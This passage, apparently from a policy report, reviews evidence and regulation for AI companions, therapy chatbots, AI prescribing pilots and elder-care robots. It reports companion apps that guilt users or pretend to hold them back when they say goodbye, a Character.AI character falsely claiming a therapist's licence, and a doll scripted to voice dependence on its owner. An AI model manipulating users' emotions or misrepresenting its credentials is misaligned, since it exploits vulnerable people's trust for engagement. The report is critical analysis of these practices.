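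Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that went without AI for two weeks than in the group that went without it for one day. Two weeks after the ban ended, the gap was 0.16. The two-week group also met more people face to face and spent the same amount of time working. Their mood and broader well-being did not change detectably.

Most of these people were not looking for friendship. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84.4% of them, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. When asked how their social lives had changed, some wrote that they had put questions to friends, relatives or colleagues instead of an AI.

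Suppose a student stuck on a statistics problem asks ChatGPT and gets an answer in a minute. Asking her flatmate would have taken longer, but they would have spent an hour together. A narrow statistics tutor would replace the flatmate just as well as a general assistant does, and a law against flattery and feigned affection would not stop either from doing so.

The effect is small, and the trial has two weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and those who had may have made a point of seeing friends or expected to feel better. The later result also comes from fewer people, because 76% of the two-week group answered the follow-up survey but only 66% of the one-day group did. If the one-day participants who didn't answer were the least lonely, their absence explains part of the gap between the groups.

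Daily time on AI did not predict who benefited. Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, perhaps because AI had become part of more of their routines. These findings are a reason to doubt rules that treat hours per day as the main sign of trouble, such as China's two-hour reminder.

| Study | Comparison | People | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Open-ended, personal or impersonal topics; text or voice | 981 | 4 weeks | No significant effect on loneliness, socialising or dependence |
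| UBC | Friendly chatbot, unfamiliar student or journal | 296 students | 2 weeks | Only texting a student reduced loneliness |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Companion or word games | 183 | 3 weeks | No significant overall effect on social health |
| Hedrih | Replika for severely lonely people | College students in China | 5 months | Loneliness eased |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold model; emotions or politics; memory or none | 2,028 UK adults | 4 weeks | More attachment to warm models; no gain or loss in well-being from warmth |
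| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | 625 US ChatGPT users | 2 weeks | Slightly less loneliness without AI |

### A year with Character.AI

Observational studies can follow people for longer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship at the second survey, and to confide in them more. Those who were still heavily involved had lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person.

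The links are weak, and the study cannot show which came first. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, when they also asked about current chatbot use. Someone whose friends had moved away that year might have turned to Character.AI as a result. Chatbot use in the first survey did not directly predict well-being in the second after the researchers accounted for later use. More than 60% of the original group also dropped out, mostly because they had left the website where they were recruited, and the heaviest users were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for differences they could measure, but unmeasured differences could still bias the results.

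404 Media describes a panel of more than 2,000 people that also lasted twelve months. Its results suggest that isolation and social chatbot use influence each other. People who felt emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased this use tended to feel more isolated at the next survey (PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Repeated surveys can establish the order of events better than a single survey, but they cannot exclude a third cause, such as a slow divorce that makes someone both lonelier and more inclined to use a chatbot.

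### How the apps keep people talking

Audits examine the product rather than what happens to the user. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises an audit of how six major companion apps replied when a user said goodbye. Five of the six used emotional manipulation. Some replies made the user feel guilty or hinted that she would miss something, and in others the character pretended to physically hold her back. In a sample of the general population, such replies significantly increased engagement.

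This research provides the clearest link between a particular design and what users do, because it both found the tactic in real products and tested its effect. One app did not use the tactic, so a companion can work without pleading with users to stay. But sending a few more replies after saying goodbye falls far short of dependence, and some people may stay to argue. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests a more worrying path to harm, in which users come to feel protective of the companion. It cites Replika users who felt guilty about "abandoning" their companions by deleting or neglecting the account. That this guilt affects people's lives remains a hypothesis.

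Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined the screens and menus of five companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. From a list of more than 130, they chose the five with the most users that focused on customisable relationships. One researcher followed a script in each app, creating an account, using the free features, then paying for a subscription and cancelling it. The researcher also stayed away for 4 hours and then 25 hours to see what notifications arrived. Two others independently marked each "dark pattern", meaning a design that benefits the company at the user's expense, intentionally or not.

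All five apps contained many manipulative design features. The researchers counted 87 cases of misleading, hidden or delayed information alone, and disagreed about only four. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement whenever the user opened a chat, and suggested similar characters whenever the user closed one. Linky had daily tasks and slot-machine games, and sent messages that appeared to come from other people.

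Most of these tricks have nothing to do with open-ended conversation. Phone games also use daily rewards, and shopping apps also hide prices. Without a comparison group of such apps, the count cannot show that companions are worse, and an app may get a higher count just because it has more screens. The test script also included only a few messages, so it captured little of the conversation. Still, consumer law already addresses hidden charges and misleading claims, so an authority could act on many of these findings without deciding what artificial friendship does to people.

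### Ways of measuring dependence

The audits and trials define dependence differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Kirk and colleagues asked people every week how sad they felt when conversations ended. At the end of the study, they also let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. Some people said goodbye out of politeness, but those who said goodbye had also reported much more sadness when conversations ended than those who didn't.

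The same researchers found that about 23% of participants liked the model less over time but were sadder to leave it. This pattern was more common with warm models and emotional topics, with one extra case for every 11 people who had both rather than neither. The category includes anyone whose ratings moved in those two directions, however slightly, so it is not a diagnosis of addiction. Overall well-being was no lower with warmer models.

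Nguyen and colleagues looked for dependence in users' messages in donated chats. They called reliance excessive when it became compulsive, excluded other people or reduced the user's control over their own decisions. They removed 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play, because a user who writes "I cannot live without you" in character may not mean it.

The donated chats cover too short a period for this subject. Among donors whose chats had usable dates, the median history was about two and a half hours, although a few long histories raised the average to 92 days. Nearly two-thirds of conversations showed signs of overreliance, but with so many short histories, those signs cannot all reflect relationships that slowly went wrong. Some users may have already been in distress when they started and shown it on the first day.

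Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) relied on users' own accounts in *Frictionless Love*. They extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with a companion from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities, and sorted the descriptions into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and guardian. They then inferred signs of addiction from the harms users described, using a standard list of six: preoccupation, using the companion to manage moods, escalating use, distress on stopping, disruption to life and failed attempts to quit.

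Posts about AI romantic partners most often described mood management and strong attachment. Damage to daily life and offline relationships appeared more often in posts about AI coaches and guardians. If that pattern is real, a ban on virtual partners for minors, like China's, misses coaches and guardians, even though those roles sound much more respectable. But forum posts are a skewed sample, especially since the researchers took only popular ones from the large Character.AI forum. Users may also blame a coach for missed work more readily than a romantic partner.

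In interviews with 18 companion users, researchers at Aalto University in Finland found that such reliance often deepened in stages, much as it does between people (Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*). Many had started using a companion during loneliness, grief or a break-up. Some used the companion to rehearse difficult conversations, such as one with a supervisor, before having them in person. A count of messages would not show whether someone was rehearsing a conversation or avoiding it.

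### Rare harm, children and long relationships

An average can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a warm chatbot worsened the emotional health of one user in 50 by half a standard deviation and affected nobody else. The average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, well inside the margin of error even in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. To find such a group, researchers have to decide beforehand whom to look for and recruit enough of them. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* concludes that studies have documented dependence and loss of human contact in some groups of users, but nobody has measured how often companions cause them in the population.

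Trials like these are even less able to detect an effect on suicide. The four-week trial followed 2,028 people, for a total of about 156 person-years. At the global rate of about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, we would expect 0.014 suicides, or about one in every 70 trials of that size. The absence of deaths in such trials is therefore no evidence that the deaths alleged in court had another cause.

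The trials also enrolled adults or university students, while the strictest laws protect children. Researchers watch participants for distress and limit how long they chat, but a 13-year-old who talks to a character until three in the morning has no such supervision. It is reasonable to guess from what we know about adolescence that companions affect children more than adults, but these experiments did not test it.

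Regulators have better evidence about particular features than about companionship as a whole. Experiments support a rule against companions pleading with users who want to leave. Limits on simulated affection also have support if the aim is to reduce attachment, but nobody has shown that less attachment makes the average adult healthier. The case for restricting companions' memory is weaker still.

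A company could answer more of this question by comparing warmer and colder versions of its system for a year among consenting adult users. Kirk and colleagues have shown that researchers can vary warmth precisely in an open-ended system, so companies can no longer reasonably say they lack a method. A regulator would have to require publication, because a company that profits from attachment has little reason to release an unfavourable result.

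## Medicine: AI that prescribes and AI that counsels

Medicine is a good field for comparing bounded tasks with open conversation because its regulators usually demand evidence before a company sells a treatment. Since October 2026, software in Utah has been able to prescribe acne creams to patients without a doctor's visit. No chatbot has US marketing authorisation to treat a mental illness, although one now treats patients under a federal pilot scheme. Many people confide in chatbots that no health regulator has examined.

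### How Utah lets software prescribe

Prescribing normally requires a professional licence. In 2024 Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree to relax such a rule for one AI product for a limited, supervised period. The agency that regulates the industry must also join the agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Utah's first prescribing agreement, with Doctronic, started in January 2026. Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. A physician checks the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random 10% or so of later ones, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

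Nolla Health's software goes further and writes the first prescription. A patient pays $4.99 a month, answers questions about her health and uploads photographs of her face. The app calculates a severity score and chooses from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. It refers severe or complicated cases, and anyone who might need a pill, to a human clinician. Patients check in weekly, and a clinician takes over if the treatment isn't working.

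*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes oversight that loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review prescriptions after the software issues them. After that, they check a weekly sample. Nolla also sends the state monthly reports on how many patients it has served and how they fared, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

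The contract, like the task, is narrow. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with its partners limits the relief to twelve months and to the services in Nolla's proposal. Nolla is interested in prescribing birth control but would need a signed amendment first. It may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm, and it may not advertise the agreement as the state's endorsement.

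### What a hundred checked prescriptions can show

Staged review works because each prescription is a small, complete decision. A physician can look at the same photographs and answers as the software, decide whether the cream is suitable, and stop it before the patient receives it. Most cases are also independent, so physicians' checks can be used to estimate the error rate. If they find no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions, the rule of three puts the serious error rate below about 3%. If they still find none after 500, the bound falls to about 0.6%.

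Random sampling protects later patients less well. If 1% of Doctronic's renewals were wrong, physicians would need to sample about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding even one mistake. By then the software would have issued about 3,000 renewals, some 30 of them wrong. Thirty wrong renewals of a blood-pressure drug would be more serious than thirty unsuitable acne creams, which would mostly cause sore skin. The same sampling schedule can therefore be adequate for one narrow task and weak for another.

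A reviewing physician can also miss what the software missed, because both see the same record. Some acne treatments, for example, are unsuitable in pregnancy, but a photograph does not show whether a patient is pregnant. If the app words the question poorly and she doesn't mention her pregnancy, the record will leave it out.

Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but KSL's report gives no error rate. Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, Deseret News (2026) reported at the launch. Agreement with physicians is a useful standard, though physicians can be wrong too.

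In a letter on 20 April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The consumer group Public Citizen objected to the pilot's stages, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Utah nonetheless added three more health pilots in October. State officials told KSL that board members had helped develop Nolla's pilot.

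Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, described the renewals as "giving something that is not human a medical license" (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). He wants the software to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. He isn't necessarily against AI prescribing in principle, and evidence could satisfy him.

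### Utah regulates therapy chatbots and Illinois bans them

Utah also signed one of these agreements for a conversational product in December 2024, more than a year before it let software renew a prescription. The company, ElizaChat, makes an app that aims to improve teenage students' mental wellness. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*, the company had to pass severe cases to trusted adults and had 30 days to correct the app if it strayed into conversations that only a licensed therapist may hold. Utah's AI office could hardly have set a quota of approved conversations, so it relied on an emergency procedure and a chance to fix mistakes.

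The state's 2025 law on mental health chatbots, HB 452, continues this approach. It covers generative AI that talks to people much as a therapist would, if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can treat or help manage a mental health condition. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI, and the supplier may not sell users' identifiable health information. A supplier that files and follows a written safety policy gains some legal protection. The law does not require a clinical trial.

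An Illinois law of August 2025 forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, with consent, keeping notes, but they may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy is exempt.

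No trial result would exempt a chatbot from the Illinois ban, so the ban looks more like an objection on principle than Utah's law does. It may also protect an occupation, a motive that none of the four explanations covers. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers supported the bill, and its members both know the dangers and have an interest in who may do the work.

Other states have mostly restricted what a chatbot may claim. Nevada's 2025 law bars companies from representing that their AI can provide mental health care, and a California law in force since January 2026 prohibits AI from implying that it holds a health professional's licence. Many of the 2026 companion laws contain similar rules. These rules work well against the Character.AI "therapist" that claimed a licence, but they do little about a character that gives the same advice while being presented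 as a best friend.

### The Food and Drug Administration and the claim on the label

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Software that supports a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not a device. *General Wellness* (2026), guidance that FDA reissued in January, adds that the agency does not intend to examine low-risk products sold only for general wellness.

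The wording can decide the matter. A claim to manage stress is a wellness claim, while a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder is a medical one. A maker can even mention anxiety, provided it claims only that a healthy routine "may help living well with anxiety". An FDA (2025) presentation gives three examples of apps for mental health, to which a companion makes a fourth:

| Product | How the FDA treats it |
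|---|---|
| Daily motivational tips to reduce stress | Not a device |
| A daily coping technique for patients diagnosed with anxiety | The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Computerised behavioural therapy for a psychiatric disorder | The FDA regulates it |
| A companion sold as a friend who helps you unwind | Probably a wellness product |

The exemption applies only to low-risk products, so it could in principle exclude a companion. A product is not low-risk if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology that may endanger people without specific controls. But the guidance's examples of such technologies are lasers, sunlamps and electrical stimulation of the brain. None of its examples of risky products concerns conversation, dependence or suicide. It does warn that being in the wellness category does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

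### The committee meeting of November 2025

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked outside experts how it should judge generative AI that treats mental illness. The agency had by then authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none were generative AI for mental health, according to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The chair excluded broadly available AI tools from the discussion, which left out the chatbots that most people use.

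The FDA described a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression who has refused therapy. Committee members thought it could shorten waiting times and reach more people. They worried that it might miss signs of danger, give unsafe advice, change after an update or make patients dependent. They wanted trials that compare it with something better than a waiting list, count the safety events it misses and begin under a clinician's supervision.

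The agency then asked the committee to consider versions with progressively less clinician involvement. Selling the chatbot without a prescription to people already diagnosed with depression seemed acceptable to the committee only if the depression was mild and the evidence was as strong as for supervised use. Letting the chatbot diagnose depression was much riskier, because current systems could not reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal thoughts. Letting it diagnose and treat several conditions was the riskiest. For children, members wanted large paediatric trials before prescribed use and were very uncomfortable with any use that bypassed a clinician.

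This ranking fits the risk and testing explanations together, because the committee grew stricter as the task widened, as the patients became more vulnerable, and as fewer people were watching. One member, Tom Maddox, also argued that regulators may need to limit what non-human systems are allowed to do, since reminding users that they are talking to a machine is not enough. His concern was also harm, because he worried that people would trust automated advice too readily.

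Several speakers criticised the boundary between wellness and therapy. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, argued that the categories overlap and that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Sneha Dave, who runs an organisation for young patients, wanted the FDA to regulate companions as devices. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, asked the committee not to change the boundary. He said existing guidance dealt with the main risks and that Ash repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose them.

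A year later the FDA still had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to a *Science & Tech Spotlight* that the GAO, Congress's audit office, published on 20 November 2026. Two companies have advertised an FDA designation that speeds up review but doesn't guarantee approval. The FDA has authorised more limited software, such as Rejoyn, an app that Click Therapeutics originally developed. Doctors prescribe it alongside ordinary care to adults with depression who take antidepressants.

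### What the Therabot trial found

The best-known trial of generative AI therapy appeared in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. Nicholas Jacobson's team at Dartmouth College had built a chatbot called Therabot to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Early versions, trained on support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, gave unsafe or useless replies. The team replaced that material with conversations that experts had written.

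The researchers recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. Among people with depression, scores on a 27-point symptom scale fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. The difference was still there four weeks later. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more in the Therabot group.

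A waiting list is a weak control because people on it know they are not yet being treated, while people who receive a new treatment may feel better because of the attention. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of having something kind to talk to every evening. A comparison with an ordinary friendly chatbot would have shown whether the therapeutic design matters, which is what a regulator most needs to know.

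The trial tested Therabot with a clinical team supervising it. Staff read every message in near real time, while software looked for signs of crisis and offered users ways to get help. Staff contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written, about one intervention for every four users. Even if none of the 106 users had come to serious harm, the true rate could still be nearly 3%, by the rule of three.

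At the FDA's meeting, Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. That seems too harsh, because a randomised trial has found sizeable effects. But a single trial that compared treatment with a waiting list is weak evidence for a product that millions of people might use alone.

### Woebot's scripts

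Woebot, a scripted chatbot launched in 2017, should have had an easier time with regulators if unpredictable replies were the only obstacle. Clinicians and writers wrote its replies in advance, and the software interpreted what the user typed and chose a reply. An inspector could in principle have read every line it might produce. In an early two-week trial with 70 students, those who used Woebot had fewer symptoms of depression afterwards than those who received an e-book.

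Woebot closed its app on 30 June 2025, after about 1.5 million people had used it. Its founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorisation. She also said the technology was moving faster than the regulator, which had no settled way to assess the large language models the company wanted to adopt.

The FDA did not refuse Woebot, so Woebot's closure is not evidence that the agency rejects AI counsellors. But it does show the limits of the testing explanation. A script makes a chatbot's replies predictable, but it doesn't show whether months of those replies make a depressed person better. Only clinical trials can show that, and they cost the same whether a person or a model writes the replies. Meanwhile, Woebot's users could get livelier conversation from general chatbots whose makers ran no such trials.

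### Conversation under supervision

The FDA has since let one company treat patients with a generative AI therapist that the agency has not authorised. Under a scheme called TEMPO, the FDA agrees not to enforce certain rules while a company gathers data from actual care. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* limits the scheme to clinician-supervised treatment of certain conditions, including depression and anxiety, and excludes devices that could pose a serious risk. The FDA expects the companies to apply for authorisation eventually.

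In August 2026 the FDA admitted Limbic, a London company, to a pilot. In Limbic's service, Unpacked, a voice AI conducts 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone for people on Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for older Americans. Clinicians review the content and each patient's progress, receive alerts in real time, and can take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot*.

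Unlike Nolla's physicians, Limbic's clinicians do not step back after a set number of cases. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that advises makers of medical software, explains why a conversation is harder to retest. A developer can run an old acne photograph through every new version of a model and compare the answers. But an old conversation can't be reused past the first reply that changes, because the patient would then have said something different. A major update may need a new study with live people.

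Limbic ran a study that assigned 227 volunteers to one session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same kind of model inside Limbic's system of safety and clinical checks. Twenty-two clinicians scored the transcripts without knowing which was which. Limbic's system averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of therapists' competence, against 3.2 for the ordinary models, and it also scored higher than the human therapists. But high scores for one session do not prove that a patient will recover, and the study excluded people who reported a risk of harming themselves.

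The component that detects such risk is less impressive. It scored 0.69 on F1, a measure that combines the share of dangerous messages a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A detector could get that score by catching 69% of dangerous messages and being right in 69% of its alarms, or by catching 95% and raising nearly as many false alarms as true ones. The second would be far safer for patients but more tiring for clinicians, and the F1 score alone doesn't show which kind Limbic has.

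Unpacked would appear to break the law in Illinois, where a supervising therapist may not let AI conduct the conversation. The FDA's decision not to enforce its own rules does not change that, so regulators can reach opposite answers about the same product. The FDA may become more flexible still. In an August 2026 discussion paper, it considered accepting more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

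### Who has to provide the evidence

An acne app can prescribe while a therapy chatbot needs a clinician involved, and the harm a mistake could do explains this better than published evidence of benefit does. Therabot has been tested in a randomised trial, whereas KSL's account cites no published results for Nolla's 10,000 test cases. A bad cream usually does limited damage, which shows within weeks and stops when the patient stops using it. But if a therapist, human or artificial, fails to notice that a patient is suicidal, the patient may die before anyone can correct the mistake.

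That reasoning does not extend to companions. Suppose two companies offer a depressed woman nearly the same nightly conversation. One calls it treatment for depression and needs FDA authorisation or a supervised pilot. The other calls it a friend who helps her relax and can sell it immediately without either. Her risk is about the same in both cases, because it depends on the conversation and her state of mind. EU medical device law has the same gap.

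The rule also gives companies that want to reach lonely or depressed people quickly a good reason to avoid gathering evidence. A chatbot becomes a medical device if its maker runs a trial and advertises that the chatbot relieves depression, but it keeps the exemption if the maker runs no trial and promises only to reduce stress.

The FDA could narrow the gap without a new law, since its regulations let it infer intended use from a product's design and how a company sells it, as well as explicit claims. Utah's test of what a reasonable person would believe works similarly. Either test could also cover general assistants, and the proposal to classify companions in the EU by function might too.

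Limbic sensibly excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or an eating disorder from Unpacked, an experimental chatbot treatment with clinicians on duty. Companion apps don't have these exclusions, so someone too ill for Unpacked can still use one without supervision.

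## Companion robots for older people: PARO, ElliQ and Hyodol

Some public bodies deliver companion robots to people's homes. New York State's Office for the Aging supplies ElliQ, a talking tabletop device, and South Korean local governments supply Hyodol, a doll that tells its owner it loves her. Care homes in several countries use PARO, a robotic seal that makes animal noises but cannot talk. PARO is the least open-ended of the three and has the best evidence behind it. The evidence for the two that talk comes mostly from studies without a control group.

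### PARO, the seal that cannot talk

PARO weighs about two and a half kilos and has sensors in its artificial fur. When someone strokes or speaks to it, it cries like a seal, blinks and moves its flippers and neck. It learns the name people give it, and its gestures become more affectionate with use. A Japanese government research institute modelled it on therapy with live animals, and care homes mostly use it with people who have dementia. It has no language model, and residents usually see it in sessions that staff start and end.

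In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (2017), Moyle, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 28 Australian care homes, with 415 residents who had dementia, to a working PARO, a toy version with its movement and AI switched off, or usual care. Sessions lasted 15 minutes and took place three afternoons a week for ten weeks, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Families of dementia patients see positive effect of social robot seal*.

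The working PARO improved residents' mood and agitation compared with usual care, but it outperformed a switched-off PARO only at getting residents to engage with it. On a standard agitation questionnaire, though, Moyle and colleagues found no difference between the groups. Much of the calming effect may therefore come from holding something soft or from a break in the afternoon. A working PARO costs thousands of dollars more than a plush seal, so a care home that mainly wants calmer residents could try the toy first. A home that wants a withdrawn resident to start responding has some reason to pay for the robot.

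*Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* also describes research in which residents with milder dementia and less agitation gained more from PARO. The researchers recommended using it only with people with low to moderate agitation, which excludes the residents staff most need help with.

In *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement*, Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026) tested whether PARO helps when staff do little more than put it on a table. They randomly assigned six Japanese group homes to hold one-hour sessions once or three times a week for a month. Among the 85 residents analysed, the burden that carers felt from residents' symptoms fell by 3.3 points more on a 60-point scale with three weekly sessions than with one (95% interval 0.3 to 6.3). The symptoms themselves fell by 2.0 points more, but the 95% interval narrowly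 included zero.

The trial had no group without PARO, and COVID-19 stopped it well short of the planned 147 residents. The residents who saw PARO more often already had milder symptoms at the start, and the care workers who rated the symptoms presumably knew how often each resident saw it. Seven of 92 residents dropped out. Nobody reported any harm, but the researchers had excluded residents who seemed to dislike PARO, animals or plush toys, so the trial provides little evidence about distress. Takanori Shibata, who invented PARO, co-wrote the paper.

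### ElliQ and the 95% figure

ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, looks like a small table lamp with a tablet beside it. It starts conversations without waiting for a command, reminds its owner to take medicine, suggests exercises and places calls. In May 2022 New York's Office for the Aging announced that it would give ElliQ to more than 800 older people. Lodewick (2022) describes the agency's mission as helping people to stay in their communities and avoid publicly financed care, so the state could save money if a companion kept someone out of a nursing home.

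One widow told Fortune (2023) that she seriously wondered whether she could have got through months of grief without ElliQ. When she fell in her TV room, the device responded to her call by phoning a neighbour and then her daughter. Stories like hers are good evidence that ElliQ can help somebody, but the state made a much larger claim.

ICAA's *ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) reports that in August 2023 the agency and the company announced a 95% reduction in loneliness from a pilot with more than 800 New Yorkers. But in late September, Fortune reported that just over 300 of the planned 834 people had received an ElliQ, so the 95% figure can hardly describe 800 users.

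It is also unclear what fell by 95%. Intuition Robotics addressed that question in *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program* (2024), starting with usage, which came to more than 30 interactions a day. Using a device often is different from feeling less lonely. The 95% figure is also implausible as an average fall in loneliness scores. The UCLA Loneliness Scale, used in several studies of these robots, runs from 20 to 80. Someone who starts at 44 is 24 points above the minimum, and cutting that gap by 95% would take her to about 21. Trials of other robots have found changes of a few points.

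More likely, 95% of the people who answered a survey reported some improvement. That result would depend heavily on who answered, because people who had stopped using the device would be the least likely to reply. If 300 people received an ElliQ, 200 completed the survey and 190 of those felt less lonely, the agency could report 95%, even though the 190 would be only 63% of recipients.

The pilot had no control group either, so even a perfect survey could not separate ElliQ's effect from other changes. People tend to enter such schemes at a bad time, such as soon after a husband's death, and many would feel somewhat better a year later without any device. Intuition Robotics also added generative AI to the version it launched in January 2024, which makes conversations freer than the ones New Yorkers had in 2023.

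### Hyodol, the grandchild

Hyodol is a soft doll that looks like a seven-year-old. It reminds its owner about meals and medicine, sings, runs quizzes and asks daily about mood, pain and sleep. In one local scheme, holding its hand for more than three seconds sends an emergency message to a guardian or official, according to Smart City Korea's *Delivered AI companion robot (Hyodol) to households living alone in Jangam-dong, Uijeongbu-si*.

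The company counts about 14,500 dolls in use, some of them in nursing homes or with private owners (Malay Mail, *South Korea turns to AI dolls to combat elderly loneliness*, 2026). *7살 손주 ‘효돌이’로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통* (구, 2026) reports that the doll had reached 185 local governments by June 2026, but gives a total of only about 500 dolls there. That would be fewer than three per government, which is hard to reconcile with the company's count.

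Older versions of Hyodol chose their replies from about 7,000 scripted dialogues (The Asia Business Daily's *AI Companion Robot Hyodol Caring for Elderly Living Alone*). Users often complained that the doll could not keep up a natural conversation. It can now also converse using ChatGPT, so its conversation is open-ended rather than limited to a script.

The scripts had already created the relationship, though. Kim Ji-hee, who heads the company, wrote a greeting in which the doll tells a returning grandmother "I waited for you all day" and asks to come along next time. The doll also asks her to hold its hand. Kim deliberately made it dependent on its user because many older Koreans spent their lives providing for a family and feel empty when nobody needs them. Korean local governments pay for the doll to say this to 80-year-olds, while Washington State will ban chatbots from expressing similar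 loneliness when a child tries to leave.

### Six months with the doll

*Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) followed 278 people with an average age of 81, nearly all of whom lived alone. After about six months, their average score on a 15-point depression scale fell from 6.7 to 5.1. The number at high risk of depression fell from 92 to 51. Loneliness fell from 44.0 to 41.3 on the UCLA scale, and people took their medicine more reliably.

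These people also received home care and remote interviews about their mental health, and there was no control group. The first survey took place between December and March and the second between July and November, so winter may account for some of the low mood at the start. The company supported the research. Among 14 people whom clinicians had diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms, neither depression nor loneliness changed significantly, although a real effect could easily go undetected in a group that small.

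Depression scores improved by 4.7 points among people who started free conversations most often, compared with 1.0 point among those who did so least. If conversation caused this difference, restricting Hyodol to reminders would remove its most useful part. But people may also talk more once they feel better, and each group had only about 20 members.

Another reason for caution is that depression scores also fell among people given a simpler device. *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community* (2025) describes how a Korean public health centre gave 100 frail people a smart speaker that asked prescheduled questions about their health and passed calls for help to a control centre. Unlike Hyodol, the speaker did not play the part of a grandchild. On a depression questionnaire that both studies used, scores fell by 1.7 points over six months with the speaker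 and by 1.1 with Hyodol. The participants differed and neither study had a control group, so the speaker may not be better, but the comparison gives no reason to credit Hyodol's personality with the improvement.

### A robot with people behind it

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports the best of the recent trials of talking robots in private homes. Murayama and Takase recruited 73 lonely people who lived alone in and around Tokyo, and randomly chose half of them to receive a small robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks. Loneliness fell by 3.7 points on the UCLA scale with the robot and by 0.6 points without it, a difference of 3.1 points (95% interval: 0.4 to 5.9).

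But human operators wrote BOCCO emo's personal replies. The robot recorded what someone said, sent the recording to an operator, and read out the operator's answer. Relatives could also send messages through it. The trial is therefore better evidence for regular contact with kind people through a robot than for artificial conversation. An authority that cited it to justify replacing the operators with a language model would be removing what may have worked.

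The effect was also less than half the 7 points the researchers had treated as meaningful when they planned the trial. Five people dropped out. The control group received no other service, so the trial cannot show whether a weekly telephone call would have done as well.

*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) found both positive and null results. In one study of 60 older people living alone, an AI care robot reduced loneliness, isolation and depression over two months compared with a control group. Another study grouped Hyodol users by how they used the doll. Some groups became less lonely or depressed, but the changes were not statistically significant.

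### Closer to the doll, and lonelier

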